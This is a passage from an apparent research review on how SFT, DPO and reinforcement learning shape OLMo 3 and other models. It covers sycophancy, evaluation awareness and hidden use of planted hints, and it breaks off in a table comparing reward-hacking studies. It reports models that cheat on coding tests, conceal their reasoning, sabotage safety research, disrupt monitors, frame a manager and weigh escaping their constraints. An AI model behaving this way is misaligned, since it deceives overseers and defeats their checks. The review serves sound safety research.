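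Comparing training stages this way doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data, so Blank and colleagues changed the data and trained again. About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs use Qwen3 32B for every preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B for every rejected one. On the researchers' test, the large Qwen model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Training on the other large part of the data, where GPT-4.1 picked better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half of the increase seen with the full data. When the researchers swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

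The mathematics of DPO suggests why the teachers matter. DPO acts as if each answer *y* earned a reward of β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), where π and π₀ are again the answer's probability during and before DPO. If teacher C writes all the preferred answers and teacher R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

ln(*p*_C(*y*) / *p*_R(*y*)),

the logarithm of how much more likely C is than R to write *y*. Training therefore moves the student towards whatever C does more often than R. Blank and colleagues approximate this for sycophancy by ln(*s*_C/*s*_R), where *s* is each teacher's sycophancy rate. For the two Qwen models the value is about 3.1. Two teachers with rates of 9% and 0.4% would give the same value as two with rates of 45% and 2%, so even a fairly honest teacher could make a student more sycophantic if its partner hardly ever yields.

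The researchers trained 15 students on pairs of teachers from the Qwen, OLMo 2 and Llama families, and this quantity explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But larger models are often more sycophantic, so pairs that differ greatly in sycophancy may also differ greatly in ability. The regression therefore cannot fully distinguish a student that learns specifically to yield from one that learns to resemble a larger model in general, including its tendency to yield.

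The contrast between preferred and rejected answers is an important cause of the increase in sycophancy. When the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with DPO. Six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did.

Almost nothing in the preference data looks sycophantic. Only 4% of the examples are multi-turn conversations, and users correct a fact in only 11, each time with good reason. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. Taken individually, the pairs therefore train the model to correct users.

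Blank and colleagues found that removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy either, and that 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a better detector in the same setting and reduced sycophancy slightly by removing 30,000 pairs.

In the subliminal learning experiments, preferences rarely passed between models with different starting weights, but here the trait passed from Qwen teachers to OLMo and Llama students. The teachers' answers were also ordinary text, which carries far more information about its author than a list of numbers does. Nobody has identified what in the answers carries the trait.

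### Can a developer avoid it?

The clearest evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose official DPO stage slightly lowered sycophancy on both Blank and colleagues' test and SycEval. Blank and colleagues then reran DPO from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, using the same prompts but new answers written by the two Qwen models. This more than doubled sycophancy relative to the SFT checkpoint. The base model, prompts and algorithm were the same in both cases, so the choice of answers decided whether DPO made the model more sycophantic.

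Sycophancy under bare challenges depends at least partly on the training recipe, because a developer can avoid the increase by taking answers from a larger pool of models. Fel and colleagues kept the Qwen pairs but penalised the model during DPO whenever its preference between two answers depended on an internal direction associated with sycophancy. OLMo 3 7B then kept nearly all of DPO's gains on ability tests, while its sycophancy stayed near the SFT level. Ordinary data filtering reduced sycophancy only by giving up some of those gains, much as a lower learning rate would. The method also worked for OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, but it does not remove the sycophancy that was there before DPO.

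Part of SmolLM3's preference data also comes from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, yet preference training lowered its SycEval score. However, those pairs contain written reasoning, and Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 with its reasoning switched off. One would therefore expect SmolLM3 to yield more when it reasons. If it does, Hugging Face and Ai2 would both have made their models more sycophantic by choosing the same two teachers.

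The results for OLMo 3 also differ between tests. DPO added 20 points in Blank and colleagues' test but only 3.3 on SycEval. A ceiling does not explain the gap, because the odds of yielding, which allow for the different starting points, rose about 3.5-fold in the first test and only 15% in the second. The type of pressure may matter. In most of Blank and colleagues' challenges, the model is only told that it is wrong, while SycEval's challenges include a false answer and often an argument for it. The questions also differ, and a different mix would have changed SycEval's average, because DPO made OLMo 3 yield more on maths (from 46.9% to 53.5%) and less on medicine (from 86.7% to 82.2%).

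### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Huang and Cai separate how much a model yields to an opposing opinion from how its yielding varies across questions. In one of their accounts, someone bakes cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and, because of the allergy, uses peanuts in place of chocolate chips. For Hermes-3, a model that Nous Research built on Llama 3.1 8B, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own Instruct model, built on the same base, it rose from 0.49 to 0.60. A tester who used only this account would call Hermes-3 far more sycophantic.

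To find out where such patterns come from, Huang and Cai predict how strongly pressure affects a released model on each question. They first use only an earlier checkpoint's behaviour without pressure, and then add that checkpoint's own response to pressure. The measure is the share of the remaining error that the addition removes,

*I* = 1 − SSE(without pressure + under pressure) / SSE(without pressure),

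where SSE is the sum of squared errors on questions left out of the fitting. The baseline matters because some accounts are so ambiguous that any model wavers on them, and two models could look alike for that reason alone.

For Tülu 3 8B, the base model removes 3% of the error, the model's own SFT checkpoint 44% and its DPO checkpoint 85%. Meta's Instruct model, which was trained from the same base with a different recipe, removes 19%. Most other lineages with an SFT stage look similar. But when Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the OLMo 3 base, the base model removes 33–94% of the error, so without SFT and DPO the final pattern can stay much closer to the base model's.

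The DPO checkpoint should resemble the released model, because only a fairly light final stage of training separates them. The base model's low figure is therefore better evidence than the DPO checkpoint's 85% that post-training forms the pattern.

Chance is a more serious problem. Huang and Cai's intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs, and nobody has trained Tülu 3 twice with different random seeds to compare the patterns. If a second run also removed only 19% of the error, we could infer nothing about the recipes from the difference between Tülu 3 and Meta's model. This is a real possibility, given how much some cognitive biases varied with the seed in Itzhak and colleagues' experiments.

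Still, the pattern affects how to test a model. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of questions on which pressure changed Tülu 3 70B's answers most. A list based on that model's own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, and one based on a related model from another developer was 50% correct. Random guessing would be 20% correct, so the two developers' models share some weak points.

### The same fault at two laboratories

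Suppose two laboratories' models each give in to the user on 30 of 100 questions. If their weaknesses are unrelated, both models will give in on about 9 questions. If their weaknesses are the same, both will give in on all 30. Each model's average is 30% either way, so comparing averages can't distinguish the two cases.

Real models can be close to the unrelated case. On a second set of 240 questions, about factual claims, *S* was 0.37 for Meta's Instruct model and 0.31 for Hermes-3, but knowing how one of them responded to pressure removed at most 8% of the error in predicting the other. Both models are sycophantic at similar rates, but not necessarily on the same questions. If Meta trained its model to stand firm on the questions where it yields, Nous Research could not assume that the same training data would cover the questions where Hermes-3 yields.

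Two models may share a cause of sycophancy even if they yield on different questions. The Qwen pairs made both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 more sycophantic, despite their different base models and SFT data. One ingredient may make a model yield more often overall, while the rest of its recipe, or chance, determines which questions it yields on. Matching patterns would be stronger evidence of a common origin than matching averages, because they are much less likely to arise by chance. The surest way to identify a shared cause is to change the suspected ingredient in both pipelines and see whether both rates fall. Training each model on the Qwen pairs with several seeds would also show whether a common teacher makes its students yield on the same questions.

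## Which training stages change evaluation awareness, values and openness about reasoning?

DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic when it was challenged without a supporting argument, but in another test it made the model say less often that it might be under evaluation. The same training stage can therefore increase one unintended behaviour and reduce another, so researchers have to track each behaviour through training separately.

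### When OLMo 3 starts to mention tests

In June 2026, Bharadwaj and Kirk traced these remarks through OLMo 3's training in a follow-up to the Goodfire and AISI study. That study found that remarks about being tested were nearly twice as common in OLMo 3.1 32B Think as in OLMo 3 32B Think. The only difference between the two models is that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR, so the extra training very probably raised the rate, though Ai2 ran it only once.

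To find out when the remarks appear, Bharadwaj and Kirk gave each checkpoint 444 prompts from five of that study's safety benchmarks, eight times each, and used the same judge.

The rate was about 1% at the end of ordinary pretraining, high throughout SFT, much lower after DPO and higher again through RLVR. Over ten RLVR checkpoints it rose by about 1.5 times on average, and by 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress, whose prompts are the most realistic. The rates on the five benchmarks mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that training changed a general tendency rather than the response to one kind of prompt.

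The 1% figure overstates the importance of SFT, because the released base model, which had also gone through mid-training and long-document training, already voiced awareness in about 15% of runs. A reader who tested the checkpoints in between traced most of this increase to the long-document stage. Much of that stage's data is scientific papers, some of which may describe how researchers test language models, but nobody has identified the documents responsible. The start of SFT is also poorly covered. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, on Hugging Face, contains checkpoints saved every 25 steps during a rerun of the first 100, so that researchers can see how early the rate changes.

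### Why does DPO lower the rate?

The training data explains the high rate during SFT, because 21% of the DeepSeek-R1 answers that the model imitates on safety prompts contain a remark about being tested. On the same prompts, Bharadwaj and Kirk found such a remark in 8% of the preferred DPO answers, written by Qwen3 32B, and in 1.6% of the rejected ones, written by Qwen3 0.6B. They suggest that DPO lowers the rate because 8% is still well below 21%, so the model learns from many preferred answers without such a remark.

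Readers objected that DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and here the preferred answers contain more remarks than the rejected ones. A simplified calculation shows the problem. Suppose answers differ only in whether they contain a remark. Let *a* be the share of preferred answers with one, *b* the share of rejected answers with one, and *q* the model's own rate before DPO. If the two answers in a pair are independent, minimising the standard DPO loss gives a new rate *p* with

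*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *a*))]^(1/β).

The bracket exceeds 1 whenever *a* is larger than *b*, whatever the value of *q*. With *a* at 8% and *b* at 1.6%, it is about 5.3, so DPO should have multiplied the odds of a remark by 5.3 if β is 1, and by more if β is smaller. The same kind of reasoning correctly predicted that the Qwen pairs would make OLMo 3 more sycophantic, but it wrongly predicts an increase in remarks about tests.

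The drop also depends on the prompts and the size of the model. Heidari and colleagues also scored OLMo 3's earlier checkpoints on their honesty prompts, with a different judge. The table shows the share of outputs with any sign of stated awareness:

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final Think model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

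With 3,000 outputs per checkpoint, a difference of less than about one percentage point could easily be chance. By that standard, SFT raised the rate at both sizes, DPO lowered it only in the smaller model, and reinforcement learning clearly raised it only in the larger one. Nearly all the counted outputs contained weak or ambiguous signs. Heidari and colleagues cut each output at 1,024 tokens, so they would have missed remarks late in a long chain of reasoning.

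One possible reason for the drop is that the simplified calculation ignores how the model itself would have answered. *Where do LLM values come from* reports training an OLMo 3 checkpoint with DPO on pairs whose preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. The model still became less safe, because the preferred answers were much less safe than the ones it would have written itself. Qwen3 32B's 8% might lower OLMo's rate in the same way, as Bharadwaj and Kirk originally proposed.

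Alternatively, DPO may make the model say less about what it notices. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) asked OLMo 3.1 32B whether researchers had disturbed its internal activity. After DPO, the model answered "no" more often, both to this question and to unrelated questions with no clear answer, but its ability to tell disturbed from undisturbed activity did not fall. Heidari and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The internal direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones is almost identical after SFT, after DPO and in the final model (a cosine similarity of at least 0.998), so DPO seems not to have changed the internal distinction.

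DPO can also improve this kind of self-report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied DPO to OLMo 3.1 32B's SFT checkpoint and to the base model of Google's Gemma 3 27B, using 5,000 of OLMo's preference pairs. Both models became able to detect changes to their internal activity more reliably than chance. In one OLMo run, the rate of correct detections exceeded the rate of false alarms by 9.8 points. The best Gemma run reached 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's own finished model. This is one of the few experiments that apply the same training stage to two developers' models, although both received the same preference pairs.

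Bharadwaj and Kirk's prompts suggest another explanation. Whether a user is testing a model's limits is relevant to whether the model should refuse a harmful request. If DPO makes the model less likely to refuse, it may spend less of its reasoning on that question. This would explain why the larger model's rate did not fall on honesty prompts, but it would not explain the smaller model's fall.

The model copy that Ettinger and colleagues trained only to imitate the preferred answers could help decide between these explanations. If this copy also mentions tests less often, the low rate of such mentions in Qwen3's answers is probably enough to explain the drop. If its rate stays high, the contrast between preferred and rejected answers must cause the drop in some way that the simplified calculation leaves out.

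### Reinforcement learning at OpenAI

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports a similar rise in a closed model, OpenAI's o3, during part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On a set of alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 voiced awareness of being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tasks. On ability tests, the share stayed at zero.

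Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured metagaming, their term for reasoning about rewards or monitoring that goes beyond the task's scenario. For example, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted a program. Metagaming increased on both alignment and ability tests.

In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. o3 also did not become much better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked afterwards. Training therefore seems to have changed how often the subject comes up in its reasoning rather than how well it recognises a test.

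The incentives in the scenario also mattered. In one test, the model is told that it is being evaluated and that a high score will prevent its deployment. Evaluation awareness rose during training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would prevent deployment. If RL had strengthened a verbal habit everywhere, the rise should have appeared in both versions.

The OLMo 3.1 and o3 runs both used reinforcement learning to improve the abilities of a model that reasons in writing. Neither developer set out to reward remarks about tests. The two models have different developers and base weights, and probably share very little post-training data. The rise in such remarks in both models is therefore evidence for a convergent pressure, though there may also be a shared inherited cause, since both learned from web text that discusses AI tests. OLMo had also learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's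 remarks during SFT, so RLVR may have strengthened that habit instead of creating it.

Claude may be a third case. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 voiced more evaluation awareness as training went on. It ended at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic trained the two models with different procedures. That account does not identify the stage responsible.

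Researchers don't know why reinforcement learning has this effect. One reader of Bharadwaj and Kirk's study suggested that some checks accept only a few of the correct answers, so a model earns more reward by guessing which answers the check will accept. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a check that accepts only a few correct answers and one with a check that accepts all of them.

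The remarks about tests may also be part of a broader change in how closely the model examines a prompt. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) scored how well OLMo 3 distinguishes coherent from incoherent descriptions of a source's methods. The score was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, 0.53 after OLMo 3's reinforcement learning and 0.61 after OLMo 3.1's longer run. Bharadwaj and Kirk found the same pattern for remarks about tests. But the model barely improved at spotting fabricated statistics, where its score rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

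Later training can change the effect again. Between the end of this part of o3's training and the model's release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log scenario but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the scenario where high scores prevent deployment. The rate at which the model falsified logs also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight in the log scenario or had only stopped writing it down.

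### Values and refusals

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied OLMo 3 7B Instruct with 43,960 dilemmas from the test that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had used to compare companies. These pit 265 values against each other in pairs. A judge model scores how strongly the answer favours each value, and the researchers turn the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players. It gives each value *i* a score *s*ᵢ such that the probability that *i* wins against *j* is

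1 / (1 + e^(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)).

Safety-related values, such as care for people who have experienced trauma, rose in the ranking during SFT and fell during DPO. *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the work, reports that the ranking changed most during Instruct's own SFT and DPO stages, less during the earlier Think SFT, and least during reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues could predict changes in values during DPO from the data alone. For each value, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes answers favouring that value. For each DPO pair, they took the difference in activity between the preferred and rejected answers and measured how far this difference points in the value's direction. They used the average over all pairs as the predicted change. Predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 means both rank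 in the same order. In the longer account, 1% of a dataset was enough for similar predictions.

The correlation is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because most of the change came from the model refusing less after DPO. For some values, the answer that favours them most strongly is nearly always a refusal, so these values all fall together when refusals become rarer. The 265 values therefore provide far fewer than 265 independent checks of the method. When the researchers wrote a version of the test without refusals, the values still tended to move together, though less closely, so the changes may reflect a broader difference between cautious and permissive answers.

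*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) measured harm directly and found the same effect of DPO. OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers to 39.3% of requests disguised as role-play after SFT, and to 70.0% after DPO.

DPO does not have to make a model more permissive. In the longer account, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a subset of OLMo's pairs raised the values linked to refusal instead. The algorithm and the texts were the same, so the labels determined the direction of the change. The swapped pairs also changed the model more than the original ones, perhaps because they reinforced what SFT had already taught it.

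### Does the model admit using a hint?

A model's written reasoning is useful for oversight only if it mentions what influenced the answer. Dhoot tested this by planting a wrong answer in a block of metadata next to an exam question. Four OLMo 3 checkpoints each answered 100 questions, 20 times per question. Dhoot used only questions that the base model had answered correctly at least twice in four tries without the planted answer.

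The base model gave the planted answer in about a tenth of runs. The rate nearly doubled after SFT, fell slightly after DPO and was lowest after RLVR. Among the runs that followed the hint, the SFT checkpoint hid the hint's influence 43% of the time and the DPO checkpoint more than half the time. RLVR changed this rate little. The base model had the highest concealment rate, but this is an artefact of its poor formatting. In most of these runs, it repeated the question at great length.

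After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it did not match the metadata, and then gave the planted answer anyway. After DPO, it more often altered a step of the calculation or reinterpreted the question until the planted answer seemed to follow.

The concealment rate covers only runs where the model follows the hint, so it can rise even if the share of all runs with concealed hint use barely changes. Suppose the model follows the hint in 19% of runs before DPO and 17% after it, roughly as Dhoot describes, and conceals having done so in 43% of those runs before DPO and 52% after it. Concealed use then rises from 8% to 9% of all runs, while admitted use falls from 11% to 8%. So the main change may be that the model admits using the hint less often, just as it makes fewer remarks about tests. Dhoot found a similar pattern on a second, smaller set of questions, but both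 sets used the same kind of hint.

### Variety and attitudes to risk

The earlier comparison of OLMo 3's Think and Instruct routes showed that the same sequence of stages can reduce the variety of a model's answers at different points. Karouzos and colleagues also asked how much of this loss is a fault. A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers even if it knows as many correct solutions as before, so they measured variety among the correct answers alone. On HumanEval's programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of it was a side effect of greater accuracy. The share remaining was 57–64% on maths problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

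The loss was largest on questions about contested values, where variety may matter most. The Think route lost 78% of the base model's variety on these questions. Averages over tasks can also hide a stage's effect on particular tasks. In Instruct, reinforcement learning removed only 5% of the base model's variety across all 15 tasks, but 37% on school maths problems, where the reward favours one standard method.

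The later training stages seem to have little effect on attitudes to risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles. Reasoning models mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, whatever the wording. Conversational models were much more sensitive to wording and to the order of the options. OLMo 3 7B Think and Instruct also differed in this way, but Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR in these models' checkpoints.

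They suggest that the two models diverged in the first SFT stage, because both come from the same base. But Instruct starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, so it went through that stage too. If that stage made Think more consistent, Instruct's own SFT must have undone part of the effect. The lack of an effect from DPO and RLVR is also only moderate evidence, since the test uses variations on just three pairs of gambles.

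### Does RLVR make models less safe?

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether RLVR preserves safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it does. The researchers tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 1,418 harmful requests before and after training on maths or programming. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

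The average hides a difference between starting models. The table shows the share of harmful answers on the largest set, of 1,000 requests:

| Starting model | Before | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% (two methods) | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (maths), 14.9% (code) | not tested |
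| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% and 50.3% (two datasets) |

Only the maths model, by far the least safe at the start, improved. The larger Instruct model became somewhat worse on this set, by more than sampling error would explain, but hardly changed on the other four. RLVR reduced safety much less than SFT did when applied to the same model, but other developers trained the two SFT models on different data, so the comparison can't show that the algorithm caused the difference.

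Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let *s* be the probability that a way of answering is safe, *g* the probability that it earns the reward, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best model under this penalty weights each way of answering by *w* = e^(*g*/β), so its safety changes by

Cov(*s*, *w*) / E[*w*],

where both terms are averages over the starting model's answers. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. But the argument treats each prompt separately, whereas the practical worry is that training on maths problems changes how a model answers harmful requests. It also depends on the penalty, which OLMo 3's reinforcement learning does not use.

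Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that RLVR has costs that benchmark scores don't show. Their own measurements concern factual questions, not harmful requests. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions that all the 14-billion-parameter models attempted, the reinforcement-learning model was slightly less accurate (10.0% against 12.5%), and its confidence matched its accuracy less well.

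This drawback is not specific to RLVR either. A version of the 14-billion-parameter model trained with SFT on reasoning left 102 questions unanswered, nearly the same number as the version trained with reinforcement learning. The outcome was better for DeepSeek's much larger models. R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, and was both more accurate and better calibrated on the questions they shared. Tu and colleagues rely on other researchers' work for the claim that reasoning models are easier to jailbreak and leak more private information, and they say that such drawbacks are not unique to RLVR.

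The two papers are therefore compatible. RLVR on maths or code may barely change how a model responds to plain harmful requests, while a model that reasons at length answers more questions it shouldn't and gives attackers more text to exploit. Neither paper tests whether RLVR makes a model more aware of being evaluated, and that awareness could affect its answers to harmful requests.

The table below summarizes the results for each stage. It counts each developer's model family as one pipeline, even if researchers tested several sizes or routes. Most rows are based on OLMo 3 alone, so they show what Ai2's data and methods did at a stage, which may not generalize to other developers' pipelines.

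| Behaviour | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Pipelines tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, on safety prompts | Up | Down | Up | 1 for SFT and DPO, 2 for reinforcement learning |
| Mentions being tested, on honesty prompts | Up | Down at 7B, unclear at 32B | Up at 32B, unclear at 7B | 1 |
| Favours safety-related values | Up | Down | Little change | 1 |
| Complies with harmful role-play | Not compared | Up | Not compared | 1 |
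| Hides its use of a hint | Unclear, because of the base model's formatting | Up | Little change | 1 |
| Gives varied answers | Down | Down | Slightly up in Think, slightly down in Instruct | 1 |
| Chooses gambles by average payoff | Possible source of the Think–Instruct difference | No systematic change | No systematic change | 1 |
| Answers harmful requests | Up | Not tested | Down or slightly up, depending on the starting model | 1 |
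| Leaves factual questions unanswered | Down | Not tested | Down, but no further than SFT in Qwen2.5 14B | 1 for SFT, 2 for reinforcement learning |

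## Does learning to cheat in training lead to wider misalignment in every developer's models?

In Cho and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning on maths or code did little harm to most models' safety, but the training used checks meant to accept only correct answers. If a check is flawed and a model learns to cheat, the result may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025, after they fine-tuned models on insecure code and the models gave harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions. If learning to cheat has the same effect, flawed training tasks could make many companies' models misaligned without any company intending it. Researchers have tested this by teaching models from several developers to cheat, and their results conflict.

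### Anthropic's result

Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues) in November 2025. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, the researchers took a pretrained model and taught it to cheat on coding exercises. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the exercises came from real environments Anthropic uses to develop Claude. Claude reportedly has great difficulty finding the cheats unaided, so Anthropic told the model about them, either in the system prompt or through synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, that it trained on before reinforcement learning.

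Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on tests unrelated to the exercises. They hid their intentions, sabotaged safety research, disrupted monitoring, cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues. The security company Evoke Security (2025) reports that the models hid their intentions in 50% of responses and, in 12%, sabotaged code that would help researchers detect cheating. In one test, a customer's request contained a coded offer from hackers to free the model in return for secret access. The model declined, so a test that counted only actions would have found nothing wrong, but in its reasoning it had weighed the chance to shed its safety constraints against the risk of getting caught.

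Scores on all the misalignment tests rose sharply when the model learned to cheat, which suggests that cheating was the cause. Two later papers describe the controls. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) reports that the documents alone did not raise misalignment in Anthropic's experiment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) lists three measures that prevented misalignment: stopping the cheating, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

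Inoculation prompting is the most informative of these controls because the model still cheats. If the wider misalignment disappears, cheating alone is not enough to cause it. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", which would happen only if it regards cheating as bad.

The size of Anthropic's effect may not be typical. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, point out that Anthropic tried several sets of documents and chose one partly because it caused little misalignment before reinforcement learning and a lot afterwards.

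### AISI's reproduction on open models

In a study published in March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at AISI used OLMo 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models to test whether the result depends on Claude or on Anthropic's private methods. The training tasks were programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Each task offered three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

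In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. Golechha and colleagues trained four models in this setting, with three strengths of penalty for drifting from the starting model. In most of these runs, the model learned to cheat despite the instruction.

In the document setting, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats, then went through a short stage of SFT. Reinforcement learning followed, with no hints in the prompt and two random seeds per model. Both OLMo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did, so the GPT-OSS runs can't show what cheating leads to.

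The researchers took six misalignment tests from Anthropic and dropped two that worked badly for open models. They also replaced the judges, which had marked gibberish and evasive answers as misaligned, with a single judge that counts only clear ill intent. The rates are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's. The table shows the most affected prompted runs and all the document-trained runs that learned to cheat:

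| Run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupts a monitor | Frames a colleague | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, OLMo 7B, no penalty | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompted, OLMo 7B, penalty 0.02 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B, no penalty | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted, OLMo 32B, no penalty | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 6.4% |
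| Documents, OLMo 7B, seed 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Documents, OLMo 7B, seed 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Documents, OLMo 32B, seed 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Documents, OLMo 32B, seed 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

Each published combined score is the sum of the four rates divided by six, so the scores seem to count the two dropped tests as zeros. Averaging over the four remaining tests would raise the range for these prompted runs from about 4–6% to about 6–10%. In a separate search over prompt wordings and penalties, one OLMo 32B run reached a published score of 8.6%.

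The highest scores come mostly from one test. In it, an AI trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate a violation. OLMo 7B framed the manager in 65% of trials with one seed and 39% with the other. In the 65% run, this test supplied more than four-fifths of the combined score, while only 2.5% of answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. These results look more like a weakness in one kind of situation than general misalignment.

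To isolate the effect of cheating, Golechha and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. In the document setting, OLMo 32B was significantly more misaligned than this baseline. The result for OLMo 7B was less clear, because its baseline also drifted towards misalignment. In the prompted setting, the baseline used a penalty of 0.02, but three of the four runs in the table used none, so those three runs differed from the baseline in the penalty as well as the cheating. Most prompted models still scored above the baseline on the monitor and colleague tests, though GPT-OSS 120B was barely above it.

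The documents also significantly raised the misalignment of OLMo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B on their own, before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened at Anthropic. A researcher who compared only the original and final models would have attributed this increase to cheating.

Even so, the scores are not negligible for models of this kind. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 32B on insecure code, the method first used to demonstrate emergent misalignment, and the model's combined score rose by only about 4 points.

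### Cheating without documents or hints

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) left out the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on a varied set of flawed coding environments, where the models discovered cheats on their own. They designed some of the environments so that no single cheat would work everywhere, but both models eventually found one that did.

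GPT-OSS and Kimi both learned to cheat often. When GPT-OSS cheated, its reasoning usually included an explicit statement of intent, such as "let's cheat", while Kimi's never did. The cheating carried over unevenly to new tasks, including a chess game against a strong program. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried one idea and then stopped.

The models showed almost no wider misalignment after learning to cheat. About 1% of their answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, and their scores on Anthropic's six tests were close to zero. The exception was Kimi, which sometimes tried to disrupt a monitor, but it had also done so before training, so learning to cheat could not be the cause.

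Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to induce wider misalignment. They trained the model for about 50 more steps with a warning in the prompt that cheating would be terrible, so the model had to disobey to keep earning rewards by cheating. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but scores on the misalignment tests barely changed.

When the researchers fine-tuned the same two models on bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done, both became broadly misaligned. But imitating bad examples differs from learning to cheat by trial and error, and a model could be vulnerable to one but not the other.

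The reinforcement learning may also have been too weak. Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble training Kimi, and they discarded the end of the GPT-OSS run because the model had started producing random text. They acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds and that longer or better-tuned training might have changed the result.

### What differed between the studies

The table compares the three studies. A dash marks a detail that neither of the later studies gives for Anthropic's runs:

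| | Anthropic | AISI | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained Claude model | OLMo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B |
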